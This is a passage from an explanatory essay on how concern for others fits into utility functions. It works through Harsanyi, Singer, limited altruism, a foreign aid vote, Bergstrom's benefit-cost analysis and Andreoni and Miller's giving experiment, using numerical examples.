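Ines could accept all of this and still vote to keep the water rules. Harsanyi says that a person's impartial preferences may or may not have much influence on what she does, and that they may guide her thinking only very rarely. This leaves open what connects Ines's two rankings.

The two rankings might be connected through Ines's concern weights. On this model, a single function guides her choices, and moral reflection can change it. Suppose she thinks hard about what a drought is like for Marta, and Marta's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Keeping the rules now comes to 13.5 and sharing the water to 14, so she changes her vote. She is still partial to herself, and her impartial ranking has affected her choice only by changing Marta's weight in her personal one.

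In *Selfishness, Altruism, and Rationality* (1982), Margolis instead gives each person two selves, one selfish and one group-oriented, with a "Darwinian rule" for allocating resources between them. According to Crawl Across the Ocean (2010), a blog that summarised the book by chapter, Margolis makes explicit several assumptions of ordinary economic models, including that a person has only one utility function and that she cares about who has which goods but not about her own part in getting the goods to them.

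An example shows how a rule of this kind could make a difference. Each $100 that Ines gives to a farming charity raises other people's welfare by 5 units. The first $100 lowers her own welfare by 1 unit, and each further $100 lowers it by 0.1 more than the one before. If she has a single utility function that gives the welfare of everyone the charity helps a weight of 0.25, each $100 adds 1.25 to her utility before her own loss is subtracted. She gives $300 and stops, because the next $100 would lower her own welfare by 1.3.

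If she instead has two selves, she gives the first $100 if it does others at least twice as much good as it would do her, the second if at least three times as much, the third if at least four times, and so on. She again gives $300. The two models differ if a thief takes $300 from her before she has given anything. With a single function, she gives nothing this year, because she is already as poor as she was when she stopped giving before. With two selves, she still gives $200, because she hasn't yet done her share.

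A modeller could reproduce the same behaviour with one function by adding a term for how much Ines has already given. As with Grace and her slices of cake, some function will fit whatever Ines does. But this one would no longer contain only people's welfare, and Ines would be motivated partly by how much she had already given.

#### A ranking that never moves anyone

Finally, the impartial ranking may be only a judgement. Ines believes that sharing the water would be better, but she acts only on her personal function, which gives Marta a weight of 0. Marta then appears in Ines's social welfare function but not in the utility function that guides her choices. This is probably the clearest case of caring about strangers in the abstract without including them in one's utility function, if that is possible.

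It is a rather thin form of caring, though. To test it, suppose a third water plan would raise Marta's welfare from 3 to 9 and leave Ines and Paul exactly where they are. If Ines would vote for it because it is good for Marta, then Marta's weight was above 0 all along, but too small to affect the other vote. If Ines is indifferent, most of us would hesitate to say that she cares about Marta at all.

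Ines can also be described more favourably. Harsanyi notes that the impartial judge can be an outsider with no position in the society she is judging. Ines might ignore the impartial ranking when she votes as a farmer but follow it scrupulously when another country asks her to advise on its rivers. In that case she does act on her impartial judgement, but only in a certain role. To predict what she'll do, we would need to know both rankings and which role she thinks she is in.

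It may also be hard for Ines to know whether she has an impartial preference or just likes the idea of having one. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi observes that people sometimes pretend to have preferences they think fashionable or sophisticated, and may end up convincing themselves. He also discusses a drug addict who has decided to quit but seldom has the willpower. Harsanyi counts quitting as the addict's real preference if he seems serious about it, for example because he seeks medical help. Ines could similarly show that she is serious by asking her bank to send part of her pay downstream before she can spend it, much as Martin might have a friend collect his letters.

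### Ought Ines to include Marta?

So far we have asked only where Marta appears in Ines's preferences. The axioms of expected utility don't determine where Marta should appear, because Ines satisfies them whether she gives Marta a weight of 1, 0.1 or 0.

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for including strangers in 1972. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes, because you would prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance. Singer held that you also ought to help when the child is thousands of miles away and a donation would save her, since distance by itself makes no moral difference. His argument requires only that a stranger's death be bad enough to outweigh the ruined clothes, which can be true even if Marta's weight is well below 1. It doesn't depend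 on average utility or on any theorem.

Full impartiality requires more, and many people find it cold. They picture Ines caring as little about her brother as she now does about Marta. Some utilitarians answer that she should instead come to care as much about Marta as she does about her brother. When we get to know a new colleague, we discover that she is funny and brave and has a life she badly wants to go well. She was like that before we met her, so we already had reasons to care about her that we couldn't see. Presumably the same is true of people we will never meet.

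A utility function can't represent the difference between levelling up and levelling down. If Ines gives everyone the same weight, including herself, she will make the same choices whether that weight is large or tiny, because only the ratios matter. The levelling-up argument is about how warmly she should feel towards people, and it may make impartiality easier to accept. I'm less sure it shows that the weights should be equal. Anyone who got to know Paul could find some of what Ines values in him, but some of it is their thirty years of shared history, which she couldn't find in Marta however well she got to know her.

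Others think that concern should fade with social distance. On one version, Ines would give people less weight the more distantly they are related to her and the less she has to do with them. This fits how most people feel, and experiments have found that generosity falls as social distance grows. Defenders sometimes add that natural selection gave us a special concern for our relatives. That may well explain the feeling, but it doesn't justify it. A utilitarian could say just as truly that her culture taught her to value everyone equally, and that wouldn't justify her concern either.

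Harsanyi's position allows some partiality in practice. He was a rule utilitarian, so he judged an act by whether it follows the rule that would produce the most social utility if everyone followed it in such situations. An equal-chance observer might well choose a rule that lets parents look after their own children first, because children may do better that way. Marta would then count as much as anyone else in the ranking used to choose the rules, but less in the utility function that Ines acts on from day to day.

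#### A report of what one values

Another view is that the question is confused, because a utility function only describes what a person values. Readers of the LessWrong post *Humans are utility monsters* discussed this. A utility monster is an imaginary creature that gets more pleasure from any resource than everyone else combined would lose by giving it up, so utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. One reader asked why the monster's enormous utility should affect its term in the reader's own function. Another said that it would take more than one stranger's life in Indonesia, and maybe a lot more, to justify sacrificing their mother. A third replied that someone who would really make such a trade has no monster to worry about, because they simply love their family that much more than they love others.

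This seems right about utility functions. If Ines gives Marta no weight, a function that assigns Marta a weight of 0 describes Ines accurately, and a larger weight would be wrong. Since the function only describes what Ines cares about, nobody is obliged to include Marta in it. But we can still ask whether Ines ought to care about Marta. Singer's argument is about what Ines should value and do, and it doesn't depend on utility functions.

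Ines's values can also be wrong by her own standards. Harsanyi imagines a patient called Ron who asks for one medicine because he mistakenly thinks it will cure his pneumonia better than another, though his informed preference is for the other. Ines may likewise ignore people downstream only because she believes they are used to droughts and hardly mind them. If she would care once she knew better, her informed preferences already include concern for Marta. But if she knew everything about Marta's life and still didn't care, she wouldn't be making this kind of mistake, and a critic would have to call her callous instead.

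### When a little more concern makes things worse

Suppose Ines is persuaded by the impartial argument but can't bring herself to be fully impartial. It seems natural for her to raise her concern weights a little at a time. In *The Value of Limited Altruism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998) asked whether this leads to better choices, assuming that the best outcome is the one with the highest total utility.

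With only two parties, the total does go up. If Ines changes her mind because she has raised Marta's weight to, say, 0.6, then 0.6 times Marta's gain must be at least as large as Ines's loss, so Marta's gain is larger than Ines's loss.

With three parties, it can go wrong. Here is one of their examples, with our three people in it:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 100 | 80 |
| Paul | 100 | 150 |
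| Marta | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 280 |

If Ines is completely selfish, she picks option 1, which is also the better one. Suppose she starts to care about others, and gives Paul a weight of 0.8 and Marta 0.2. Option 1 comes to 100 + 80 + 20 = 200 and option 2 to 80 + 120 + 10 = 210, so she switches. She gives up 20 units of her own welfare, Marta loses half of hers, and the unweighted total falls. Her new concern for her brother has made her willing to harm a stranger to help him.

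The total can fall even when Ines raises only the weight of the person she cares about least, so the trouble doesn't come only from favouring family. Suppose one option gives Ines, Paul and Marta 100, 200 and 0, and the other gives them 200, 10 and 80. With weights of 0.6 for Paul and 0.1 for Marta, Ines picks the first, which has a total of 300. If she raises Marta's weight to 0.5, she picks the second, which has a total of 290. Marta gains 80 units and Ines gains 100, which she counts at full value, but Paul loses 190. The same problem can arise when a generation discounts the welfare of later generations less steeply.

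These constructed examples show what can happen, but not how often it does. The natural expectation is more reliable in some situations. When the choice is only how to divide a fixed amount of one resource, and each extra bit does a person less good than the last, some concern for others is always better than none. Raising the smallest weight also always helps in that case, although raising one in the middle may not. If all the weights are already close to equal, moving them towards equality does no harm in any of these settings.

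Blackorby and colleagues recommend that people with limited altruism use floors instead of weights. Ines would set the lowest level of welfare she would accept for herself, and perhaps for Paul, and then choose the option with the highest total that respects those floors. If she sets her own floor at 80, both options in the table are open to her, and she picks the one that leaves everybody at 100. If she later accepts a floor of 60, she keeps her old options and may gain new ones, so the total she achieves can't fall.

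The paper leaves open where Ines should put the floor, though it mentions a fraction of what she would have if she acted selfishly. With a floor, no single concern weight describes how Ines feels about Marta. Above the floor, she counts Marta's welfare exactly as much as her own, but once she reaches it, she won't give up anything more, however much good it would do downstream.

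## A foreign aid law: very small concern for very many strangers

Ines would have changed her vote on the water rules only if she had given Marta a concern weight above about 0.42. But those rules affected only three people. When a law affects millions, a weight far too small to noticeably affect someone's private life can determine their vote.

The essay *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* imagines a country of ten million rich people and, outside it, ten million poor people, each with a hundredth of a rich person's wealth. Welfare is the logarithm of wealth. Suppose the rich have $100,000 each and the poor $1,000, and that one rich citizen, Vera, gives everyone else the same concern weight, *a*. She could send $100 to one poor person herself, or the country could pass a law that takes $100 from each rich citizen and sends it to a different poor person.

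If welfare is the logarithm of wealth, going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much welfare as going from $100,000 to $200,000. For small changes, the change in welfare is roughly the change in wealth divided by wealth. Losing $100 therefore lowers Vera's welfare by about 100/100,000 = 0.001 units, and a poor person who receives it gains about 100/1,000 = 0.1 units, a hundred times as much.

If Vera gives the money herself, her utility changes by

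−0.001 + 0.1*a*

This is positive only if *a* is above 1/100.

Under the law, she loses the same 0.001 units. The poor gain 0.1 units each, or 1,000,000 in total, and the other rich citizens lose 0.001 each, or about 10,000 in total. Her utility changes by

−0.001 − 10,000*a* + 1,000,000*a*

This is positive if *a* is above 0.001/990,000, or about one in a billion.

(Dividing by wealth slightly exaggerates what the poor gain, because $100 is a tenth of what they have. The exact logarithm gives 0.095 units instead of 0.1, so Vera would need a weight of about 1/95 to give the money herself.)

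Suppose her weight is one in a million. Since $100 is worth 0.001 units to her, we can convert everything into dollars of her own money:

| | Vera gives $100 | The law passes |
|---|---|---|
| Her own loss | −$100 | −$100 |
| Other rich citizens' losses | $0 | −$1,000 |
| Poor people's gains | +$0.01 | +$100,000 |
| Total | −$99.99 | +$98,900 |

Vera won't give a stranger $100, yet she very much wants the law to pass. Her own loss is the same in both columns, but under the law strangers receive ten million gifts instead of one. If every rich citizen is like her, they will all hope the law passes while giving nothing on their own, and this doesn't make them hypocrites.

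The essay acknowledges that taxes can discourage work and governments can waste money. But if only a tenth of the benefit reached the poor, the law would still be worth $8,900 to Vera. She would oppose it only if about 99 percent of the benefit were lost.

We shouldn't take the $100,000 in the table too literally, since that is all the money Vera has, and each dollar matters more to her as she runs out. If she alone could pay to get $100 to every poor person, she would pay at most about $61,000. She would therefore give up most of her wealth for ten million strangers, even though she won't give up $100 for one. Few real people would probably do this, so either their weights are below one in a million or their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people, as the formula assumes it does.

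### What we can learn from Vera's bank statements

An economist who looked through Vera's bank statements would find no donations. He could conclude that her weight is below 1/100, but if he rounded it down to 0, he would wrongly predict that she'd oppose a law that costs her $100. Her bank statements would be the same whether her weight was one in a thousand or one in a hundred million. *A gentle primer on caring* guesses that many reasonable people fall somewhere in this range, selfish enough to keep their money but not to oppose the law.

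Vera's support for the law doesn't prove that she has such a weight. She might instead think everyone should do their share, and be willing to pay as long as others do. We could find out by offering her a private exemption from the tax. If she has a weight of one in a million and no other motive, she will accept, because the exemption saves her $100 and deprives one poor person of a gain that Vera values at one cent. Somebody who wants to do her share would turn it down.

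She might also support the law because she believes the rich have a duty to help the poor. In that case it's harder for her to justify keeping her $100. If she owes the money to the poor, she presumably owes it whether or not the law passes.

### One vote in ten million

Vera can want the law to pass and still not find it worth her time to vote for it. If her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, it is worth $98,900/10,000,000 to her, or about a cent. If voting takes $10 worth of her time, she should stay at home.

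The cent follows from the expected effect of her vote. A one-in-ten-million chance of causing ten million gifts is, on average, one gift, so voting does about as much expected good as sending $100 herself, but requires a trip to the polling station instead of $100. For a $10 trip to be worthwhile, her weight must be above about 1/1,000. With a weight between 1/1,000 and 1/100, she would therefore vote but not give. That range is much narrower than the one in which she merely hopes the law will pass.

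Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) used this kind of reasoning in *Voting as a Rational Choice* to explain why people vote. A selfish person has almost no reason to, because one vote so rarely changes the result. The chance of deciding a close election shrinks as a country grows, but the number of people who would benefit from a better government grows at about the same rate. A person who cares about others therefore has about as much reason to vote in a large country as in a small one.

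For example, suppose an American thinks that her candidate would make each of 300 million people better off by the equivalent of $50, and she gives each person's gain a weight of 0.1. With a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election, her vote is worth 0.1 × $50 × 300,000,000/10,000,000 = $150 to her. Almost none of this comes from her own $50 gain.

That voter has 100,000 times Vera's concern for each person. With Vera's weight, the same vote would be worth about a sixth of a cent, so the explanation works only if people care quite a lot about their fellow citizens. They needn't care enough to give them money. A dollar does about as much good for the voter as for the average compatriot, so she would give it away only if her weight were above 1. But if she gave poor foreigners a weight of 0.1 too, she should be sending them one $100 gift after another, which most voters don't do.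 Perhaps they care much less about foreigners than about compatriots, or perhaps many of them vote out of duty or habit and the $150 has little influence on them.

If Vera is already at the polling station to vote for a mayor, voting for the aid law takes no extra effort, and a weight of just over one in a billion is enough to make her do it. But her ballot is then poor evidence of her concern, because voting yes raises her expected tax bill by only a thousandth of a cent, which anyone can afford for a moment of feeling generous. A citizen who cares nothing for the poor might vote yes for the pleasant feeling and be dismayed when the law passes.

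#### Voting for a tobacco tax and smoking on the way home

*A gentle primer on caring* suggests that most people would give up their lives to save about 100,000 strangers, or fewer. This implies that they give each stranger at least 1/100,000 of the weight they give themselves. The number is a guess that isn't based on a survey. If it's right, and a law affects everyone in a country of a million people about equally, then the interests of others together count at least ten times as much in a person's vote as her own. People may also be more patient when they vote than when they make decisions for themselves.

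The essay adds that people seem to discount other people's futures less than their own. Suppose a heavy tobacco tax would lower each citizen's welfare by 1 unit now and raise it by 2 units in 20 years. A smoker values her own welfare in 20 years at 0.3 times welfare today, but other people's at 0.9 times. For herself, the tax is worth −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. For each other person, it is worth −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, and since she gives all of them a combined weight of 10, that adds 8. She votes for the tax, though she would reject it if it applied only to her. Someone who watched her smoke would underestimate how much she cares about other people's futures.

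### Counting everyone 21 times

A government might add up everybody's utility functions to decide whether the aid law is good for people in general. Suppose all 20 million people, rich and poor, give one another's welfare Vera's weight of one in a million. A poor farmer's welfare then has a weight of 1 in his own function and 0.000001 in each of the 19,999,999 others, so its total weight is about 1 + 20 = 21.

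Counting one person's welfare 21 times does no harm here, because everyone else's is counted 21 times too. The sum is total welfare multiplied by 21, so it ranks every possible law in the same order as total welfare does.

This becomes a problem when some people are loved more than others. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine that both Oskar, a widower with no friends, and Lucia, who has 40 friends, need. It would raise Oskar's welfare by 11 units and Lucia's by 10. Each of Lucia's friends gives her welfare a weight of 0.1, which adds 4 to her count, so her welfare counts 25 times and Oskar's 21. Adding up utility functions gives 21 × 11 = 231 for treating Oskar and 25 × 10 = 250 for treating Lucia. Lucia therefore gets the dose because she has more friends, even though Oskar would benefit more from it.

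The extra 4 is in addition to any misery her friends would feel without her, which already counts as a loss of their own welfare.

Hatred has the opposite effect. If 30 of Oskar's neighbours despise him and each give him a weight of −0.8, his count falls by 24, from 21 to −3. Breaking his leg would then increase the sum. *A gentle primer on caring* leaves out negative weights, on the grounds that people probably wouldn't keep them after careful thought, but a government that adds up people's actual preferences can't rely on that.

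The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this objection to utilitarianism in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person herself will have, from external preferences, which are about what others will have. If a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes, then each swimmer benefits from her admirers' preferences as well as her own. If some citizens want a scarce medicine to go to white patients, counting that preference leaves black patients worse off only because others think less of them. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences, even kind ones, violates the utilitarian principle that everyone should count for one.

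#### A toy that everybody wants

Kind preferences can do damage even when everyone agrees. *A gentle primer on caring* gives an example in which two parents can split the cost of an expensive toy for their child. The toy would raise the child's welfare by 10 units, and paying for it would lower each parent's welfare by 9. Each parent gives the child's welfare a weight of 1 and the other parent's a weight of 0.

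Each parent's utility rises by 10 − 9 = 1, and the child gains too, so all three are in favour. But total welfare falls by 8, because each parent counts the child's 10 units as a reason to accept their own loss but ignores the other parent's loss. If the parents gave each other a weight of even 0.2, each would calculate 10 − 9 − 1.8 = −0.8 and decide not to buy the toy.

By the Pareto principle in Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, buying the toy ranks higher because all three prefer it. That makes the principle less obvious when preferences include concern for others. Still, a planner who forbade the purchase would seem rather officious. Only someone who wants to maximize welfare, rather than give people what they want, has to regret it.

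#### People who aren't in the sum

Dworkin's remedy is to leave out external preferences. The sum still favors the aid law if it includes the poor, because they gain a hundred times as much as the rich lose. But governments usually consult only their own citizens. If we add up the ten million rich citizens' utility functions, each poor person counts 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 times and each rich person 11 times, which is close to equal treatment. If we remove the citizens' concern for others, each rich person counts once and the poor don't count at all.

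So double counting is a problem only for people who are already counted. Foreigners, future generations and anyone else without a vote may be counted only because other people care about them. A government that follows Dworkin would need some other reason to count them.

### Alice and Bob's bigger flat

Economists face the same question when they do a cost-benefit analysis, which compares what people would pay for a project with what it costs. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) introduces it with two flatmates who can move to a bigger flat with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and, because they are fond of each other, $50 a month for the other to have a room. Should they move if the bigger flat costs an extra $250 a month?

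They should stay if we leave out their concern for each other, since the benefits come to $200, but counting it raises the benefits to $300, and then they should move.

Suppose they move and split the extra rent. Each pays $125 for a room worth $100, and so loses $25. Alice values Bob's gains at half their size, so she should value his losses the same way. Her utility therefore falls by $25 + $12.50 = $37.50, and so does Bob's. The $300 was misleading because it included Alice's pleasure at Bob's lounge but not her regret that he has to pay for it.

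In the table for the aid law, we avoided this mistake by including $1,000 for the other taxpayers' losses. That made little difference because the poor gained so much more, but it would matter more in the many public projects where the people who benefit are also the people who pay.

The amounts people would pay to help strangers can be large. Bergstrom describes a study in which Viscusi, Magat and Forrest asked people in Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a particular hazard. On average, they would pay about five times as much to reduce it for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. An analyst who added this concern for others to the benefits would approve many projects that he would otherwise reject.

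Bergstrom argued in 1982 that analysts should add up only what people would pay for their own benefit, as long as people's concern for others respects what those others want for themselves. Milgrom came to the same conclusion in 1993, in a conference volume that also records how hard several environmental economists found it to accept. Hanemann replied that a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. That seems true, but it doesn't really answer the argument, because Alice's legitimate concern for Bob should make her want him to avoid a bad deal.

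#### Caring only about safety

The argument depends on Alice caring about Bob's money as well as his lounge. Suppose that instead of a flat, they are considering a $250 fire alarm. Each values their own safety at $100 and the other's at $50, but neither cares what the other spends. If they split the cost, each pays $125 for something worth $150 to them and is glad they bought it, so $300 is the right total in this case.

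The economist Michael Jones-Lee called this kind of concern "safety-focused" and argued in 1991 that it is an exception to Bergstrom's rule. In an intermediate case, where Alice and Bob each count a dollar of the other's spending as a loss of 25 cents, they should buy the alarm only if it costs less than $240. Bergstrom reports that Jones-Lee found the right measure for safety-focused concern lies between the purely private values and the full social ones.

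This matters for what economists call the value of a statistical life, the most that a government agency will spend to prevent one death when nobody knows whose it would be. *The Value of Human Life* criticizes agencies for basing this figure on what people would pay to reduce their own risks and ignoring what people would pay to protect others. If much of people's concern for others is safety-focused, the agencies are setting the figure too low.

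We could find out which kind of concern people have by asking whether Alice would rather Bob received a $100 alarm or $100 in cash. If she respects his preferences, she'll want him to have whichever he would choose. If she cares only about his safety, she'll want him to have the alarm even when he would much prefer the money.

#### Why the rule doesn't settle the aid law

Under the private-values rule, the aid law's benefits only equal its costs, because the poor receive a billion dollars and the rich pay a billion. This is odd, since the poor and every citizen like Vera want the law.

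Bergstrom's paper explains how this can happen. If a project would leave everybody privately better off after paying their share, everybody who cares about others in this way will approve of it too. But a project can fail that test and still please everyone, because some people are willing to lose a little so that others can gain. In Vera's case, moving money from rich to poor would please everybody, so we could attach something useless to the transfer and they would still approve. If the law charged each citizen another $10 for a giant statue, Vera would lose $110 herself and count the other taxpayers' losses as $1,100. The package would still be worth nearly $99,000 to her, so the statue would seem popular although nobody wanted it.

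Bergstrom therefore looks for a test that works once no transfers are left that everyone would welcome. Under some further technical assumptions, private values then show at least whether a society should spend more or less on something, but not whether it should have made the transfers.

#### Asking about whooping cranes

Economists often ask people what they would pay for something, and a small ambiguity in the question can change the answers a great deal. Bergstrom quotes a typical question about the most a household would pay for a programme to increase the number of whooping cranes by ten percent. It could mean "What would you pay if the cranes depended on you alone?" or "What tax would you accept if everyone like you had to pay it too?" Bergstrom thinks an analyst needs the answer to the second question, because people answering it take each other's costs into account.

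Vera would pay about $61,000 if she alone could get $100 to every poor person. If all ten million rich citizens had to pay an equal tax for the same result, she would accept at most about $8,300 each, because she would also count the burden on the other taxpayers.

Real answers may have less to do with either question. When researchers later asked people why they had said they would pay to restore wildlife, about 40 percent said they wanted to do their "fair share". Others mentioned the pleasure of knowing that the animals would continue to exist, or of having contributed to a good cause. Somebody who wants to do her fair share may name whatever sum she thinks others would pay, as Edwin does with his $300, and we can't work out a concern weight for cranes from that sum.

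### When each person's utility includes the other's

So far, Vera has cared about other people's welfare, and Alice has cared about what Bob gets and pays for himself. But people who love each other often want each other to have whatever they want, including the things they want for others. We can write this down by giving Alice a weight *a* for Bob's whole utility, and Bob a weight *b* for hers:

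U_A = w_A + *a*U_B

U_B = w_B + *b*U_A

Each utility now depends on the other, which looks circular. But if we replace U_B in the first equation with the right-hand side of the second, we get U_A = w_A + *a*w_B + *ab*U_A, and therefore

U_A = (w_A + *a*w_B)/(1 − *ab*)

Suppose Alice's welfare is 6, Bob's is 4, and both weights are 0.5. Then U_A = (6 + 2)/0.75, or about 10.7, and by the same method U_B is about 9.3. These values satisfy the first equation, since 6 plus half of 9.3 is about 10.7.

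The circularity causes no trouble here because each effect is smaller than the last. If Alice's welfare rises by 1 unit, Bob's utility rises by 0.5, which raises hers by another 0.25, which raises his by 0.125, and so on. Her utility rises by 1⅓ in total. In general, her utility is her own welfare plus half of Bob's, divided by 0.75. The division doesn't change how she ranks her options, so she makes the same choices as if she had given Bob's welfare a weight of 0.5.

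#### Too much love

If the weights are larger, the echoes may never die down. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) collects several examples of what can go wrong, some from earlier work by the economist David Pearce.

If both weights are 1 and both people have a welfare of 1, each person's utility must be 1 more than the other's, which is impossible.

If both weights are 2, there is a solution, but it's absurd. When each person's welfare is 1, both utilities are −1, and when each person's welfare rises to 2, both utilities fall to −2. Two people who care deeply about each other would therefore be better off with lower welfare. Pearce pointed out that no sensible process could lead to this solution. If Alice's welfare falls by 1, that should lower Bob's utility by 2, which should lower hers by another 4, and so on without end.

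The equations can also have more than one solution. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Then both utilities could be 0 or both could be 1, so the couple might be unhappy or happy together, and the equations don't determine which.

With two people and positive weights, the system is well behaved as long as *ab* is less than 1. For larger groups, Bergstrom's *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) shows how to study the well-behaved cases with dominant-diagonal matrices. In the simplest version, the weights each person gives to everyone else must add up to less than 1, so that each round of feedback is weaker than the last.

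Even then, the results can be a little unfair to generous people. Suppose Rosa gives each of her two sisters a weight of 0.4, while they give Rosa and each other 0.2. Solving the equations shows that the two sisters each count Rosa's welfare at about 0.26 of their own, but each other's at about 0.30. This is because a treat for one of them also pleases Rosa, so the sister who gives it benefits two people she cares about. Rosa is getting something she wants, so one could call this fair, but she also gets fewer treats than she would if she cared less about her sisters.

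#### Vera's tiny weight turns out to be too large

Vera gives a weight of only one in a million to each of 19,999,999 other people, so her weights add up to about 20. That is harmless as long as she cares only about their welfare. There would be too much love if all 20 million people instead gave this weight to one another's whole utility. Each of Vera's gains would then please everyone else slightly, their pleasure would please one another, and each round of pleasure would be about 20 times as large as the one before.

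We can still solve the equations, as we could when Alice and Bob each had a weight of 2. The sum of everyone's utility equals total welfare divided by 1 − 20, or −19, so the sum falls whenever total welfare rises. In this solution, Vera would vote against the aid law even if it cost her nothing, because it would make other people better off.

To avoid this, everyone's weight would have to be below about one in 20 million. With a weight of one in a hundred million, for instance, each person's weights add up to 0.2, and the echoes raise the effective weight on each stranger's welfare only from 1 to 1.25 in a hundred million. That is still more than ten times the weight Vera needs to want the law.

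## Sharing money with anonymous strangers: does generosity fit a utility function?

Vera's weight of one in a million is an invented number, and we couldn't have worked out a real one from her bank statements. Economists can learn more by offering a person many chances to give money away and varying how much giving costs her.

In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), Andreoni and Miller had 176 economics students each divide tokens between herself and another student, chosen at random, whose identity she never learned. A token was worth a certain number of points to the student who kept it and often a different number to the student who received it. Each point was worth 10 cents. In one problem, a student had 75 tokens, each worth 2 points if she kept it and 1 point if she passed it on. In another, the values were reversed. Each student solved 8 or 11 of these problems, and the experimenters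 paid out one of them at random.

The price of giving is the number of points the giver loses for each point the stranger gains. It is 2 when a token is worth twice as much to the giver as to the stranger, and 1/2 when it is worth half as much. The students gave more when the price was lower, passing on an average of 12.8 out of 40 tokens at a price of 1/3 and 8 at a price of 3. At a price of 1 they gave away 23 percent, which is fairly typical. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) cites a review by Engel of 616 such experiments, in which the average gift was 28.3 percent and the most common choices were to give nothing or half.

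### Two choices that contradict each other

Someone can respond to prices and still have no stable ranking of outcomes, so Andreoni and Miller looked for choices that contradict each other. Suppose two students, Petra and Quentin, each divide 75 tokens twice:

| | Giving is expensive (price 2) | Giving is cheap (price 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Petra | She gets $4.00, the stranger $5.50 | She gets $6.00, the stranger $3.00 |
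| Quentin | He gets $12.00, the stranger $1.50 | He gets $4.50, the stranger $6.00 |

When giving was expensive, Petra chose $4.00 for herself and $5.50 for the stranger over $9.00 and $3.00. She must therefore also prefer $4.00 and $5.50 to $6.00 and $3.00, which gives her less than $9.00 and $3.00 would and gives the stranger the same amount. But when giving was cheap, she chose $6.00 and $3.00 over $4.00 and $7.00, which is better than $4.00 and $5.50 because the stranger gets more. If she thinks more money for either person is a good thing, no ranking of the outcomes fits both choices.

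Quentin's choices don't contradict each other. He couldn't have kept $12.00 when giving was cheap, because all 75 tokens were worth only $7.50 to him. He couldn't have given the stranger $6.00 and kept $4.50 when giving was expensive, because giving $6.00 would have left him only $3.00.

A contradiction can also involve a longer chain of choices. If Petra picks A when she could have had B, and B when she could have had C, she contradicts herself by picking C when she could have had A with tokens to spare. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out such chains of any length. The mathematician Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a person's choices obey GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. In this experiment the function may depend only on the two payoffs, so a modeller can't explain away Petra's contradiction by giving the same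 payoffs a different utility in each problem, as he could with Grace's slices of cake.

Some contradictions are worse than others. When giving was cheap, Petra could have repeated her earlier outcome for 67.5 of her 75 tokens, or 90 percent. Her contradiction disappears if we excuse her for overlooking a saving of a tenth of her tokens, so she scores 0.90 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. Andreoni and Miller counted a contradiction as serious if the score was below 0.95.

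Of the 176 students, 158 never contradicted themselves, and only 3 of the other 18 did so seriously. To see how easy it is to pass by luck, Andreoni and Miller simulated students who chose at random. About 78 percent of the simulated students broke the rule when given eight problems, and about 95 percent did when given eleven. So most of the real students evidently chose systematically.

### Keepers, equalisers and total-maximisers

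Simple utility functions fit 76 of the students exactly:

- 40 kept everything, so their utility could be their own payoff.
- 25 always made the two payoffs equal, as someone would whose utility was the smaller of the two.
- 11 gave each token to whoever would get more from it, which maximises the total.

The equalisers passed on more tokens when giving was expensive. With 75 tokens, they had to pass 50 at a price of 2 but only 25 at a price of 1/2, and both people got $5.00 either way. Someone looking only at the number of tokens might think these students were irrational.

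The total-maximisers come closest to Harsanyi's impartial observer, since they count a stranger's dollar as much as their own. At a price of 1, the total is the same however they divide the tokens, so their utility function doesn't determine their choice. Six of the 11 kept everything, three split evenly, one kept everything once and split evenly once, and one gave everything away. Even people who count a stranger's gains equally may therefore favour themselves when doing so doesn't reduce the total.

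Most of the remaining 100 students gave some tokens away and kept some, which is a problem for the formula we used for Nora. If a few dollars are worth about as much to one student as to another, a student with a concern weight of 0.6 should pass on every token at a price of 1/2 and none at a price of 1. To describe someone who divides the tokens, we need a curved function. Andreoni and Miller used this one:

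U = [αxᵖ + (1 − α)yᵖ]^(1/p)

Here x is the giver's payoff and y is the stranger's. α is how much her own payoff counts compared with the stranger's, so 0.5 means equal regard and 1 means complete selfishness. p, which economists usually write as rho, measures how willing she is to let the payoffs become unequal when that increases the total. At p = 1 the function is a weighted sum. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the equaliser's function. Near p = 0, she gives away the same share of her tokens whatever the price of giving.

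Andreoni and Miller sorted these students by which of the three simple types they most resembled and fitted the function to each group. We can use their estimates to work out what each group would do with 75 tokens:

| Students who resemble | α | p | Tokens passed at price 2 | Tokens passed at price 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keepers | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1 | 10 |
| Equalisers | 0.65 | −0.35 | 32 | 26 |
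| Total-maximisers | 0.58 | 0.67 | 7 | 46 |

The estimates also fit some behaviour outside the experiment. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The estimates imply that between 6 and 22 percent of people would cooperate in a version that Andreoni and Miller had studied earlier, and 20 percent did. Predictions like this make a utility function useful, though the range here is wide.

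A few students seemed to put a negative value on the stranger's money. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens each person had and let 34 students choose what the tokens were worth, up to 10 cents each. At 10 cents a token, a student with 10 tokens would get $1.00 and a stranger with 130 would get $13.00. Lowering the value to 6 cents would cut the student's payment to 60 cents and the stranger's to $7.80. Eight of the 34 students lowered the value in at least one such problem, mostly when they had less than the stranger.

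### Fifty choices each

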